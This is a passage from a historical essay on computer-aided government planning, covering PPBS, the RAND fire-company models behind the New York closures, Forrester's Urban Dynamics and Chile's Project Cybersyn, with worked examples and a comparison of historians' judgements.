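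Cockshott's frequent co-author, the economist Allin Cottrell, made a stronger case about speed in reply to another critic, Lucas Engelhardt, who had calculated that a supercomputer would take ten million million million years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, Cottrell (2021) used a method suited to the problem's simple structure, tested it on smaller cases, and estimated that the full problem would take about five minutes. This does not refute Shalizi, because Engelhardt's problem leaves out production, but it suggests caution about any argument against planning that rests on a huge estimate of computing time.

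Shalizi also argues that even with unlimited computing power, planners would need an objective function, and people disagree about what the economy should produce. Citizens could hardly vote on weights for 12 million products. They could vote on a summary, such as more children's clothing and fewer cars, but officials would then have to choose between school uniforms and winter coats, and Shalizi points out that these choices involve values just as much as the vote did. A dictator would not solve the problem, because he would have no real opinion about most of the products either. Shalizi expects that officials without an agreed method would settle these questions by internal bargaining and favouritism, which computer planning was supposed to remove.

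Cockshott's paper does not discuss where the goals come from. Cottrell gives a partial answer, that nearly all socialist theorists would distribute personal consumer goods through a market of some sort. Planners could then see what sells and adjust, much as Lange proposed. This seems reasonable for coats, but it doesn't help planners decide how much to spend on defence or on a free hospital.

Recent research has mostly made the computing look easier. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, although that is a small fraction of the Soviet product list. Fernández Salguero simulated an economy of 150 sectors and compared a planner with a market on shortages, inequality, corruption and other harms. The planner's average loss was about 0.10 and the market's about 0.31. But only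 the planner could use the table showing which industries supply which, and the program set the planner's rights violations at zero in advance. In one typical run, 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero therefore treats the result as a test of the software, not as evidence that planning works better.

On the other side, *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem as the formal question of whether some allocation in a given economy can achieve a given policy objective. It concludes that no procedure can answer this question for every possible economy. However, a planner deals with only one economy, and the question could still be easy to answer for that one.

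McAllester describes a future economy in which machines do all the work and a planning program maximises consumption, weighted by market prices, so that each purchase counts as a kind of vote. McAllester acknowledges that this gives rich people more votes than poor people, and that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. That would require a political decision about incomes before the calculation.

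## 1961–1976: Systems analysis and computer models in American government

In the 1960s American officials hoped that computers and formal analysis would help them choose between public programmes, a more modest aim than planning a whole economy. They drew on systems analysis, which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, had developed while advising the US Air Force. Systems analysis compares the costs and likely results of different ways of reaching a goal. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Charles Hitch, his comptroller, built it into the Pentagon's budget through the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS).

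PPBS sorted military spending by purpose. According to *Financing the Fight* (Hale, 2021), analysts started from a defence plan, listed different ways of meeting it and looked for the cheapest. They considered all the forces meant for nuclear retaliation together, so they could ask whether another missile submarine for the Navy would achieve more than the same money spent on Air Force bombers.

On 25 August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told his cabinet to introduce the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) throughout the government. He promised in *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (Johnson, 1965) that it would help bring a finer life to every American "at the least possible cost". Departments first used it for the spending plans they submitted in May 1966. Held (1966) explains in *PPBS comes to Washington* that they had to define their main objectives,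 analyse other ways of reaching them, and plan their spending several years ahead.

### A comparison under PPBS, and Wildavsky's objection

In 1966 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare produced one of the best-known comparisons, which Robert Grosse, an official there, later described. The analysts wanted to know where extra money for preventing disease and injury would save the most lives. They listed possible programmes, estimated what each would cost over five years and how many deaths it would prevent, and divided the cost by the number of deaths prevented. They estimated that a campaign to persuade drivers to wear seat belts would cost less than $100 for each death prevented, screening for cervical cancer about $3,500, and a programme against cancer of the colon and rectum more than $40,000.

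An official who saw these figures had a good reason to spend more on seat belts. But the ranking depended on counting deaths, so an arthritis programme looked poor because arthritis disables many people but kills few. The analysts also added up the medical costs and lost earnings that each programme would avoid, and arthritis did well on this second measure. This measure has its own bias, because saving a young lawyer counts for more than saving a retired cleaner.

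The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought choices like these belonged to politics. He saw a budget as a settlement between people who want different things, and who can often agree on a sum of money without agreeing on its purpose. One senator may vote for school lunches because they use up surplus farm produce, and another because they feed poor children. Under PPBS, the two senators would first have to agree on the main objective. If they chose nutrition, the program might have to stop using surplus produce, and the first senator might withdraw his vote.

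Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, also objected that analysts were quietly taking over decisions about goals. He distinguished "pure efficiency", in which somebody else sets the objective and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. Suppose a county asks for the cheapest way to vaccinate every child, but the last few live on remote farms that are very expensive to reach. An analyst who recommends vaccinating 95 per cent has changed the county's goal by deciding that the remaining children can go unvaccinated.

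This seems right about who should choose the goals, but political bargaining has faults that PPBS could expose. Unlike farmers, people who will die in next year's car crashes have no lobby. The seat-belt figures gave officials a reason to spend money protecting them, one that bargaining would probably have missed.

Wildavsky also argued, in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), which a Senate subcommittee reprinted, that nobody knew how to do what the system required. Departments had few trained analysts, and many activities served several purposes at once. The Public Interest's *Editors' Note* (1967) illustrates the scale of the task with education, in which 40 agencies had a part. After the first year Johnson complained that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system.

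In June 1971, under President Richard Nixon, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they no longer had to submit the special PPBS documents with their budgets. In his account of the system's end, the political scientist Allen Schick blamed the separation between the analysts and the budget staff, who had carried on much as before. Hale writes that the civilian experiment failed while the Pentagon kept the system. The public had little to do with the decision. Most Americans had probably never heard of PPBS, and it never provoked an outcry like the one over the National Data Center, a proposed federal store of computer records.

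### The square-root rule for fire engines

New York's mayor, John Lindsay, brought systems analysis into a familiar public service, firefighting. In 1968 the city and RAND set up the New York City–RAND Institute, whose most successful project was for the Fire Department. Green and Kolesar (2004) tell the project's history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, partly from the inside, since Peter Kolesar worked on it. Fire alarms had almost doubled, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of fire companies had hardly grown. (A fire company is a crew with its vehicle, either an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck.) Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour, day and night.

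The researchers slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning up five years of punch cards that nobody had analysed. They then built a detailed simulation of the department. But for the biggest questions, how many fire companies the city needed and where, they relied mainly on a simple rule that Kolesar and Blum (1973) worked out in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*.

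Suppose four available engines are spread evenly over a district of 16 square miles. Each covers 4 square miles, which is a square 2 miles on a side. With 16 engines, each would cover a square 1 mile on a side, and every journey inside it would be half as long. So it takes four times as many engines to halve the distance. In general, if a district has area A and N available engines, each engine covers an area of A/N. A square of that size has sides of √(A/N), and the average journey is some fixed fraction k of the side:

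D = k√(A/N)

In practice, fire engines and fires are unevenly distributed, so *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) checked the rule against simulated alarms in the Bronx. In the South Bronx, the average distance to the closest company was very close to 1.83/√N miles.

The department cared more about time than distance, but nobody knew how fast its vehicles went. Firefighters timed more than 2,000 journeys with stopwatches, though other firefighters threw some of the stopwatches against the firehouse walls. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner used the timings in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*. They found that a journey of D miles takes about 2.88√D minutes if it is no longer than 0.88 miles, and 1.35 + 1.53D minutes if it is longer. Doubling the distance of a short journey less than doubles the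 time, because the vehicle spends the whole journey speeding up and slowing down.

An analyst could use these formulas to estimate the effect of closing one company. With ten companies available in the South Bronx, the average distance is 0.58 miles and the journey takes about 2.19 minutes. With nine, the distance is 0.61 miles and the journey takes about 2.25 minutes, three or four seconds longer. On a busy night, when most companies are already out and only four are available, losing one raises the distance from 0.92 to 1.06 miles and adds about 13 seconds, nearly four times the delay.

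### What the average leaves out

The extra four seconds, which seems small next to the savings from closing a whole company, is an average over the whole district. A family that lived 0.2 miles from the closed firehouse and 0.9 miles from the next one would wait 2.7 minutes instead of 1.3.

The average response time also covered only the period until the vehicle reached the alarm box in the street, as Wallace and Wallace (2017) point out in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*. Another two to ten minutes could pass before the first water reached the fire, and the delay was usually longer in a crowded tenement than in a small house. They would have judged the service by deaths, injuries and damage. They quote a memo in which Edward Ignall, one of the RAND researchers, raised much the same problem and proposed using fire records to find out how much difference a minute of response time made.

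RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* reports that in buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires already serious when firefighters arrived rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile. By that estimate, an extra 0.03 miles would hardly matter. Distance could matter more on a night when the nearest three companies are all at other fires, because firefighters would have to come from farther away.

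Someone also has to decide how the department should use average times. Suppose two districts of equal size share ten available companies, and the average distance in each is 2/√N miles, where N is the number of companies in that district. Suppose also that the busy district has eight times as many alarms as the quiet one.

| Goal | Companies (busy, quiet) | Miles in busy district | Miles in quiet district | Miles, average alarm |
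|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average journey | 8, 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| Equal journeys in both districts | 5, 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Both plans follow correctly from the square-root rule and differ only in the goal they optimise for. One of RAND's later models let fire chiefs choose a balance between the two goals, which at least made the choice visible. But Wallace and Wallace say that the model behind the first closures sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of hazard and tried to equalise response times within each class. An area with quicker responses than others in its class could therefore lose a company. The city had placed its companies most densely where large fires were most frequent, so those areas had many companies to lose.

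The Wallaces also criticize the stopwatch data. They write that none of the fifteen timed units was in the Bronx, but Kolesar and colleagues list two there. The Wallaces are right, though, that the experiment timed no engines. It also left out the busiest companies, because keeping the records would have been too much work for them.

### The closures and the Bronx fires

In November 1972, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In the areas with the most fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. The changes saved more than $5 million a year. As the city ran out of money, the mayor's office asked for more closures, and analysts used the models to pick the companies whose loss should do the least harm. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations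 by 1978. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, counts about 50 units disbanded or moved out of high-fire areas between 1972 and 1976.

The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods challenged the decision in court and lost, partly because the city could point to its analysis. Politics still influenced the results. Fires peaked in the evening, but the number of companies on duty stayed the same all day. The RAND team proposed several ways to add evening crews, and the union defeated them all. Wallace and Wallace add that the city often reopened companies it had closed in white or mixed middle-class neighbourhoods.

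Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease, have argued since the 1970s that the closures set off an epidemic of fires. In their account, when firefighters arrive late, the fire ruins the building, its tenants crowd into nearby buildings, and the landlords there stop making repairs. Those buildings, overcrowded and neglected, then catch fire more easily. Rodrick Wallace's index of fire damage was fairly stable from 1968 to 1972, after the city had opened about 20 new companies, and rose steeply from 1973 to 1976. Engine companies spent 44,000 hours fighting building fires in 1972 and 63,000 hours in 1976.

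The timing fits, but the closures were not the only change. By Wallace's own figures, the department's staff fell from 14,700 to 10,200 between 1970 and 1976, so the remaining companies had smaller crews. Landlords also had a new reason to want a fire. In 1968 Congress authorised FAIR plans, which insured buildings in poor neighbourhoods that private insurers avoided, often for more than the buildings would sell for. An owner might, for example, be able to sell a building for $20,000 but collect $60,000 if it burned.

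Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, tested the effect of FAIR plans in 26 cities. They compared changes after 1968 in neighbourhoods that private insurers had left with changes in neighbourhoods where insurers had stayed, then compared that difference between states with and without early FAIR plans. The affected neighbourhoods lost an average of 313 pre-war homes per census tract, about 30 per cent of their 1950 housing. A government inquiry in 1978 had found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson.

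The way the fires ended also counts somewhat against the Wallaces. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*, a review of Bench Ansfield's history *Born in Flames*, reports that arson had almost stopped by the early 1980s. By then the city was prosecuting more arsonists and the FAIR insurer was checking properties more carefully, but most of the cuts to the fire service were still in place. Rodrick Wallace attributes the decline in fires to the fact that so much of the crowded housing had already burned down. This is possible, but the effect of losing that housing is hard to separate from the effect of the insurance reforms.

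Insurance probably explains more than the closures do about why fires started, but the closures may help explain why the fires destroyed so much. The two causes could well have worked together, since a fire set by a landlord spreads further when the nearest engine is busy or gone. There is much less evidence for the Wallaces' claim that officials meant to empty poor neighbourhoods, a policy known as "planned shrinkage". Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, openly proposed it in 1976, but the first closures had come more than three years earlier.

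The RAND side's brief published answer, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complains that the Wallaces had been repeating their allegations for more than three years and had now attached them to a paper that barely mentioned New York. The institute had closed in September 1975. By then Abraham Beame, who had opposed it as city comptroller, was mayor, and the institute had recognised that it had no supporters outside the mayor's office.

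### Urban Dynamics

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was much more ambitious. He had led the development of early military computers, and he became interested in cities after John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took an office next to his. Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) describes a computer simulation of 250 years of an imaginary city's development.

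The city has a fixed area of land for businesses and housing. Its people are managers and professionals, skilled workers, or the "underemployed", who have few skills or no steady job. At first new businesses bring in workers, who need homes, and the city grows. Once the land is full, the buildings age. Old businesses employ fewer people, old housing passes to poorer tenants, and taxes rise to pay for services, which discourages new businesses. The city then stagnates for a long time, with too much poor housing and too few jobs.

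People move in whenever the city looks more attractive than other places, and this feedback produced Forrester's most controversial result. Suppose a city has 100 jobs for 120 low-skilled workers. It builds 30 cheap flats on land where businesses had provided ten of the jobs, and 30 workers arrive from elsewhere to fill them. The city now has 90 jobs for 150 workers, so a worker's chance of having a job has fallen from 83 to 60 per cent. Forrester concluded that low-income housing programmes harmed the people they were meant to help. He recommended demolishing about 5 per cent of the slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses.

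Critics objected that Forrester had built much of this conclusion into the model. If the flats in the example go to families who already live in the city, and nobody moves in, there are 90 jobs for 120 workers. If the city also builds on empty land, it keeps all 100 jobs and the families have better homes. Forrester had based many of the model's relationships on his own judgement and on conversations with people who knew cities, without fitting them to data from a real city.

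The model also had no suburbs, although many American workers and employers were moving to them. In the model, the world outside the city could supply or absorb any number of people without changing. A poor family that left after its home was demolished therefore disappeared from the calculation, and the city's figures improved. The physicist Leo Kadanoff argued that some programmes Forrester had rejected could look better when judged by their effects on poor people across the whole country.

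Forrester was right that an obvious remedy can backfire, and critics could find his assumptions because he published his equations. A mayor who privately believed that cheap housing attracts the poor would have been harder to argue with. But unlike a mayor's opinion, Forrester's guess about migration came with computer output covering 250 simulated years, which could make it look like a finding.

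### Lee's requiem and Hoos's critique

By 1973 planners had spent more than a decade building computer models of land use, housing and transport in American cities. The planning scholar Douglass Lee reviewed the results in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" and concluded that the models had achieved none of their goals. He thought planners could always have found a cheaper way to answer the question or a better question.

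Lee accused the models of seven sins. They tried to represent too much of the city at once and to serve too many purposes, but their results were too coarse to guide decisions about a particular street. They needed enormous amounts of data and were expensive. The equations often did not behave as their builders said. The computer's own procedures introduced errors, and the many connections between parts of a model allowed errors to build up. If a traffic forecast multiplies five estimates and each is 10 per cent too high, the result is 61 per cent too high.

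Lee still wanted planners to use models, but he advised them to start with a particular problem, choose the simplest model that would help, and make it clear enough for the people who had to rely on it. The New York fire researchers had reached a similar view. Green and Kolesar write that the model for choosing firehouse sites was the simplest they built and the most influential. The researchers still faced a bitter dispute over it, because a simple model makes its goal easier to see but does not make people agree with that goal.

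The sociologist Ida Hoos made a broader attack in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). She had followed California's mid-1960s experiment of hiring aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and government information. Hoos argued that the engineers, who were experts in systems but knew little about crime or waste, treated technique as a substitute for knowledge of the subject and redefined problems to suit their methods. Unlike a missile, which has one customer and an agreed specification, a prison has to satisfy judges, guards, taxpayers, victims and inmates, who want different things. She also thought that officials bought such studies partly because they looked scientific. Her criticism applies less well to the fire project, whose researchers spent long periods with the people doing the work.

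### What governments kept

Policy analysis outlasted PPBS. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* traces the analysis offices in American government back to the Pentagon's system. These offices later spread through other agencies and to organisations outside government. Budget reforms also continued, with Nixon's Management by Objectives in 1973, which tied budget requests to agreed results, and Jimmy Carter's Zero Base Budgeting in 1977 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a Washington watchdog group, considers the central review of federal regulations another descendant of PPBS.

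The emergency-service models also lasted. More than 40 American police departments received a RAND program for allocating patrol cars. According to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, an organisation that rates fire protection for insurers still uses RAND's travel-time equation. On 11 September 2001, when about half of New York's fire companies went to the World Trade Center, the fire department used another RAND program to help spread the remaining companies across the city.

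Officials still preferred analysis that supported what they wanted to do. In 1981 New York's mayor's office asked Green and Kolesar whether the police could patrol with one officer per car instead of two. They found that the city would need about 40 per cent more cars on the street, worried that the radio system could not coordinate them safely, and suggested a trial. The mayor's office, which wanted to announce savings before an election, withheld part of their fee and threatened to sue them for the model when the two researchers refused to support the full plan.

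In 2003 Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses with the help of an updated version of the siting model. Residents protested, and members of the City Council questioned whether the model was valid. The fire commissioner answered that three months of real response times had confirmed its predictions. But Green and Kolesar learned from the department's analysts that the program could no longer give more weight to places with more fires. Nobody there understood the old code well enough to restore this feature, so the analysts made rough corrections to the results by hand.

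## 1971–1973: Project Cybersyn in Chile

Chile's attempt to manage industry with a computer began under an elected government, unlike the Soviet OGAS plan. Salvador Allende became president in 1970, promising to reach socialism through the existing constitution. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other private firms, though it had little experience of running such businesses. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes the confusion that followed. Fewer than a quarter of the firms acquired in the first year had been on the government's list of firms to take over, partly because workers sometimes seized factories themselves. The coalition parties divided the managers' jobs equally, regardless of how many capable people each party had, and in some factories workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

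Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, had to deal with much of this. He held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development corporation in charge of the nationalised companies. As a student he had worked in Chile for a consultancy run by Stafford Beer, the British management theorist, and had read his books. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to ask how Chile could apply Beer's ideas to the whole nationalised sector. Beer offered to give up any of his contracts to take part. He arrived in November, charged $500 a day, and made eleven visits of about two weeks each.

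Flores paid for the work from CORFO's budget. He later recalled that he had not needed to convince anyone, because the sums were so small compared with the rest of its spending. That probably helps explain why Cybersyn got started. OGAS, by contrast, had needed the approval of the whole Politburo.

### Central control and factory autonomy

Beer did not think a central office could run factories in detail. He based this view on the law of requisite variety, a rule from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby that Raúl Espejo, the project's operations director, discusses in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022). Variety is the number of different states a situation can be in, and a controller needs enough different responses to match it. If each of 100 factories can break down in 50 ways, officials in Santiago face 5,000 possible problems, not counting combinations.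 They cannot know the right response to all of them, so the factories have to solve most of their own problems. Beer therefore saw autonomy as a practical necessity as well as a political ideal.

Beer's "viable system model" divided an organisation into five levels, loosely based on the human nervous system. In a state company, the first level was the individual plants. The second passed information between them and upwards, and the third was an operations director who kept them working together. The fourth planned for the future, and the fifth, the government-appointed manager, set the company's general direction. The top two levels would step in only when the lower three had failed to solve a serious problem in time. He thought the same structure should repeat at every scale, with plants inside companies, companies inside industries and industries inside the nation.

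Beer accepted that this autonomy had limits, because the centre would sometimes have to sacrifice one division's needs to those of others, and only the top level could resolve such conflicts.

Beer explained the model to Allende on 12 November 1971. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012), Allende insisted that the system behave in a "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner". When Beer reached the fifth level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." The story comes from Beer, although his interpreter later confirmed it. Allende's remark equates the president's decisions with the people's, but leaves open how a worker who disagreed with him could be heard.

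### The four parts

The team named the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and divided it into four parts:

- Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, satellites or microwave links. The state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed.
- Cyberstride was the software that would check each factory's daily figures for signs of trouble. British consultants wrote a temporary version while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one.
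- CHECO was a simulator of the Chilean economy, on which officials could try out policies. It used a programming tool from Jay Forrester, whose model of cities had caused such an argument in the United States.
- The operations room was a hexagonal room with seven fibreglass chairs, where officials would look at the results on screens and decide what to do.

Engineers visited each factory, drew a chart of how it worked, and picked a handful of figures for it to report. These usually covered raw materials, energy and output. They also included the share of workers absent that day, which Beer used as a measure of "social unease". But a flu outbreak and a protest could produce the same absence figure, and it did not show what the protesters wanted.

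### How Cyberstride would handle a fall in output

Cyberstride used a forecasting method that the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens published in 1971. The method is Bayesian, meaning it gives a weight to each possible explanation of the figures and updates the weights as new figures arrive.

Suppose a textile mill normally makes 1,000 metres of cloth a day, and one day it reports 880, too large a drop to be ordinary variation. It could be a passing anomaly, such as a power cut, in which case output will return to 1,000. It could be a step, such as a broken loom, in which case output will stay at 880. Or it could be the start of a trend. If the mill is running out of spare parts, output might fall by another 120 metres to 760. All three explanations fit the first day's figure equally well, so the program can weight them only by how common each has been in the past. Say the weights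 are 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

The next day the mill reports 900 metres. The program multiplies each weight by a score for how close that explanation's forecast came to the new figure. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 metres, a forecast that misses by e metres scores exp(−e²/3,200). The program then rescales the three results so they add to 100 per cent.

| Explanation | Weight after day 1 | Forecast for day 2 (metres) | Score | Weight after day 2 |
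|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing anomaly | 70% | 1,000 | 0.044 | 15% |
| Step | 20% | 880 | 0.882 | 85% |
| Trend | 10% | 760 | 0.002 | under 1% |

A lasting step down is now by far the most likely explanation, so the program raises an alert. If the mill had reported 990 metres, the weight of a passing anomaly would have risen to 99 per cent. This example is simplified, as the real software also allowed for exponential trends and revised its forecasts as it went along.

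In Beer's design, the alert goes first to the mill's manager, who has a fixed recovery time, say five days. If mechanics repair the loom within that time, nobody else needs to know. Otherwise, the alert goes to the textile committee at CORFO, then to CORFO's general management, and in a difficult case to senior officials in the operations room, who might find cloth elsewhere.

The recovery time determines how much autonomy the mill has. If it is a month, the mill can run its own affairs, but a shirt factory that depends on its cloth may have to close for a while. If it is a day, the shirt factory is safer, but CORFO will get involved in every broken loom. Beer called the choice of recovery times "designing freedom".

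### What the team built

Chile had about 50 computers, and the national computer company could spare time on only one mainframe. The project began on an IBM machine, then moved to a less busy Burroughs when processing delays passed 48 hours. Factories sent their figures once a day at most, and the team found it very frustrating to keep reminding managers to send them. Espejo says data and reports took a few days to get through in practice, which the team called "almost real time".

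This was a great improvement on Chile's economic statistics, which had taken six months to collect. But it was too slow for Cyberstride, which was meant to detect problems early, because a manager would know about a broken loom days before the computer reported it. In *Project Cybersyn* (Shalizi, 2022), Cosma Shalizi, who also criticised Soviet computer planning, considers the software a complete flop at early detection. He adds that the delays gave busy managers little reason to keep sending figures.

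Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, only four months after Beer's first visit. By May 1973 the system at least partly covered 26.7 per cent of the nationalised companies, which together earned half of the sector's revenue.

The simulator, CHECO, never got beyond the experimental stage. When the team tested it on national statistics, the results were poor, which Beer blamed on the age of the data. Shalizi notes that Medina's book does not mention any decision-maker consulting the models.

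A prototype of the operations room was finished at the end of 1972. Slide projectors behind the wall supplied the images on its screens, which had no connection to the computer. Graphic designers had to draw new charts by hand for each new set of figures. Allende visited on 30 December, sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button on the armrest, but the room never went into regular use.

### The October strike

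In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and they blocked roads. Business associations joined them, and the United States government gave the strikers substantial financial support. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for sectors such as transport, energy and food supplies, and linked them by telex.

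Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike. Another text titled *Project Cybersyn* (Medina), an extract from her book, describes twenty telex machines clattering at once in CORFO's command centre. Officials learned from the messages which roads were open and where fuel or materials were short. One CORFO official recalled that the network helped the government coordinate the 200 trucks still loyal to it.

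People who used the network, including some outside the Cybersyn team, agreed that it helped the government survive. Shalizi accepts that it bought Allende time and a better bargaining position, but notes that officials apparently made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any principle of cybernetics. Telegrams would have worked too. The strike therefore provides good evidence for the value of fast written messages but hardly any about government by computer.

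The strike ended on 2 November with a political compromise in which Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. The truck owners opposed the spread of state ownership, and better information about roads could not settle that dispute.

Afterwards Flores became economy minister and began to lose faith in what technology could do. He still thought Cybersyn useful, but it could not cure inflation, restore foreign credit or prevent a coup. Beer drew almost the opposite lesson and proposed extending the system from production to distribution and consumption. By February 1973 he was complaining that his relationship with Flores had almost completely collapsed.

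### Who controlled the system

Beer said that workers should control Cybersyn and build the models of their own factories, because nobody was better qualified. He also planned simple operations rooms for factories, with blackboards instead of screens. The engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that the system existed.

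Accounts differ about how much say workers had. Espejo writes that engineers agreed the indicators with managers and workers. Medina concludes in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) that engineers and operations researchers "almost exclusively" set the values that triggered an alert. Both could be true, since a worker might agree that the mill should report its output but have no say in how far it must fall to trigger an alert to Santiago. But evidence from the time favours Medina. In April 1973 an engineer who modelled textile factories wrote to Beer that he had not seen one manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea, and that he feared the result might be more bureaucracy.

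There was at least one exception. Employees at Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, used the production figures to argue for bonuses. This shows that workers could use the system for their own purposes when they had access to it. But their access depended on a sympathetic manager, and Mademsa stopped all work on Cybersyn when he left.

Factory managers could also no longer count on fixing a problem before the centre found out. Shalizi quotes a passage from Medina's book which says that staff alerted the company, CORFO's telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, however, remembered sending the results to CORFO without notifying the factory managers.

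This safeguard was weak from the start because the only computer was in Santiago. The staff there saw every alert before the factory did, and only a rule stopped them from telling others before the recovery time ended. If each factory had been able to check its own figures, as any factory now could on a phone, it could have kept the warning to itself until then.

Even a working safeguard would not have answered the systems theorist Werner Ulrich's 1981 objection that people at the factory had no say in what counted as an emergency or when the government should intervene.

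### The surveillance charge and Beer's reply

In January 1973 the London newspaper The Observer reported that Chile had secretly started using the first computer system designed to control a whole economy. The Chilean magazine Ercilla wrote about Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing Qué Pasa announced that Allende's coalition "Controls Us by Computer". New Scientist warned that if Beer succeeded he would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". The American computer expert Herb Grosch replied in the same magazine that nobody could build such a system in a few months on Chile's primitive equipment, and he was glad of this because he thought the idea was monstrous.

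Beer answered in a lecture that February that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power" and designing tools for the people. He thought the recovery times protected the factories, and that the government would look only where something had gone wrong. He had also proposed giving a sample of households meters to show how much they liked or disliked what politicians said on television. The meters would have given people some voice, but only on subjects politicians had chosen to discuss, and the team built only a few prototypes.

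In private Beer was less confident. He wrote in April that his tools could become instruments of oppression if a government took them without changing how it was organised. He regarded cybernetics as a neutral science whose purpose had to come from politics, so in principle any government could use it. The military government of Brazil and the apartheid government of South Africa invited him to build similar systems that year.

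Medina considers the surveillance charge overstated, because the government could not see most of what happened in a factory from ten or twelve figures a day. This seems right about individuals, since Cybersyn counted absent workers without naming them. But the figures were few partly because typing was slow and computers were scarce, so a better-equipped government could have collected more. The critics also had a point about centralisation, even if they could not have known how the alerts worked in practice. Beer's reply described the system as he had designed it, but by then the staff were running it differently.

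### How Medina, Espejo and Shalizi judge it

Medina gives the project the most credit. She thinks its parts helped the government withstand strikes and track the economy with more recent figures, and that it shows how a state can direct engineers toward social aims other than profit. But she also criticizes the design of the operations room, which had large buttons because Beer expected the men who used it to be unable to type and wanted to do without the woman who would normally have typed for them. She adds that if workers had put their knowledge into the software, as Beer hoped, a later government could have used the software to make them easier to replace.

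Espejo believes that Cybersyn's main contribution was the viable system model, and that critics pay too much attention to the equipment. After the coup he moved to Britain and sold an improved version of Cyberstride, but found his clients more interested in advice about how to organise themselves. In the late 1980s the Uruguayan president's office used the forecasting method to follow the national economy but ignored the model, which Espejo regrets. The software could evidently be useful to a government with better computers. The case also supports Beer's worry, since the government took the tool without the reform meant to accompany it.

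Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering "dashboard", a display of key figures with warnings attached. He calls it "nonsense" to describe it as a decentralised planning system. When an alert came, the computer could not suggest where else to find cloth, for example, so managers and officials had to work that out themselves. He says the system also relied on honest reporting. If Cybersyn had become important, managers might have had the same reasons to distort their reports as Soviet factory directors did. Still, he considers the team's achievement "remarkable enough to need no exaggeration".

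Shalizi gives the most convincing account of what the system did. Espejo may be right about the model's value, but Chile provides little evidence either way, because the government never reorganised industry according to the model.

### The coup and the project's later reputation

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew his government, and he died in the palace. The new rulers questioned members of the team about the system but soon lost interest. One soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. By 1975 the regime had decided to privatise most of the nationalised companies, so it had no use for a system designed to run them.

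The Chilean public never had a real chance to accept or reject Cybersyn. Most of the workers it was meant to help had not heard of it, and hostile articles were the main way other people could have learned of it. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, though a later government might have dropped it anyway because its data arrived slowly.

Espejo and a colleague left CORFO's headquarters on the day of the coup with copies of the project's documents. Over the next thirty years Chileans almost forgot about Cybersyn. Interest returned in the 2000s, and the headlines that followed included "The Socialist Internet" and "Chile's Cybernetic Dream of Justice" (Vehlken, 2022). Medina published a detailed history in 2006 and later expanded it into a book. Espejo links the new interest in the project's politics to the banking crisis of 2008–2009 and to advances in computing.

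Many of the new admirers were on the left. Radical Philosophy's *Transitional programme*, a review of Medina's book, presents Cybersyn as the means of creating a workers' democracy and a possible source of important lessons for the present. This fairly describes what Beer wanted but omits what happened to the alerts. Shalizi suspects that the project's "cult following" comes largely from the glamorous photographs of the operations room and sympathy for Allende.

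In his 2023 podcast *The Santiago Boys*, the writer Evgeny Morozov retells the story of Cybersyn and compares its technology with that of Operation Condor, a joint campaign by South American dictatorships to hunt down their opponents. *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023) takes the comparison as a warning to enthusiasts for socialist planning with big data, because the same technology can serve completely different political goals.

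## 1965–1983: Public opposition to government by computer

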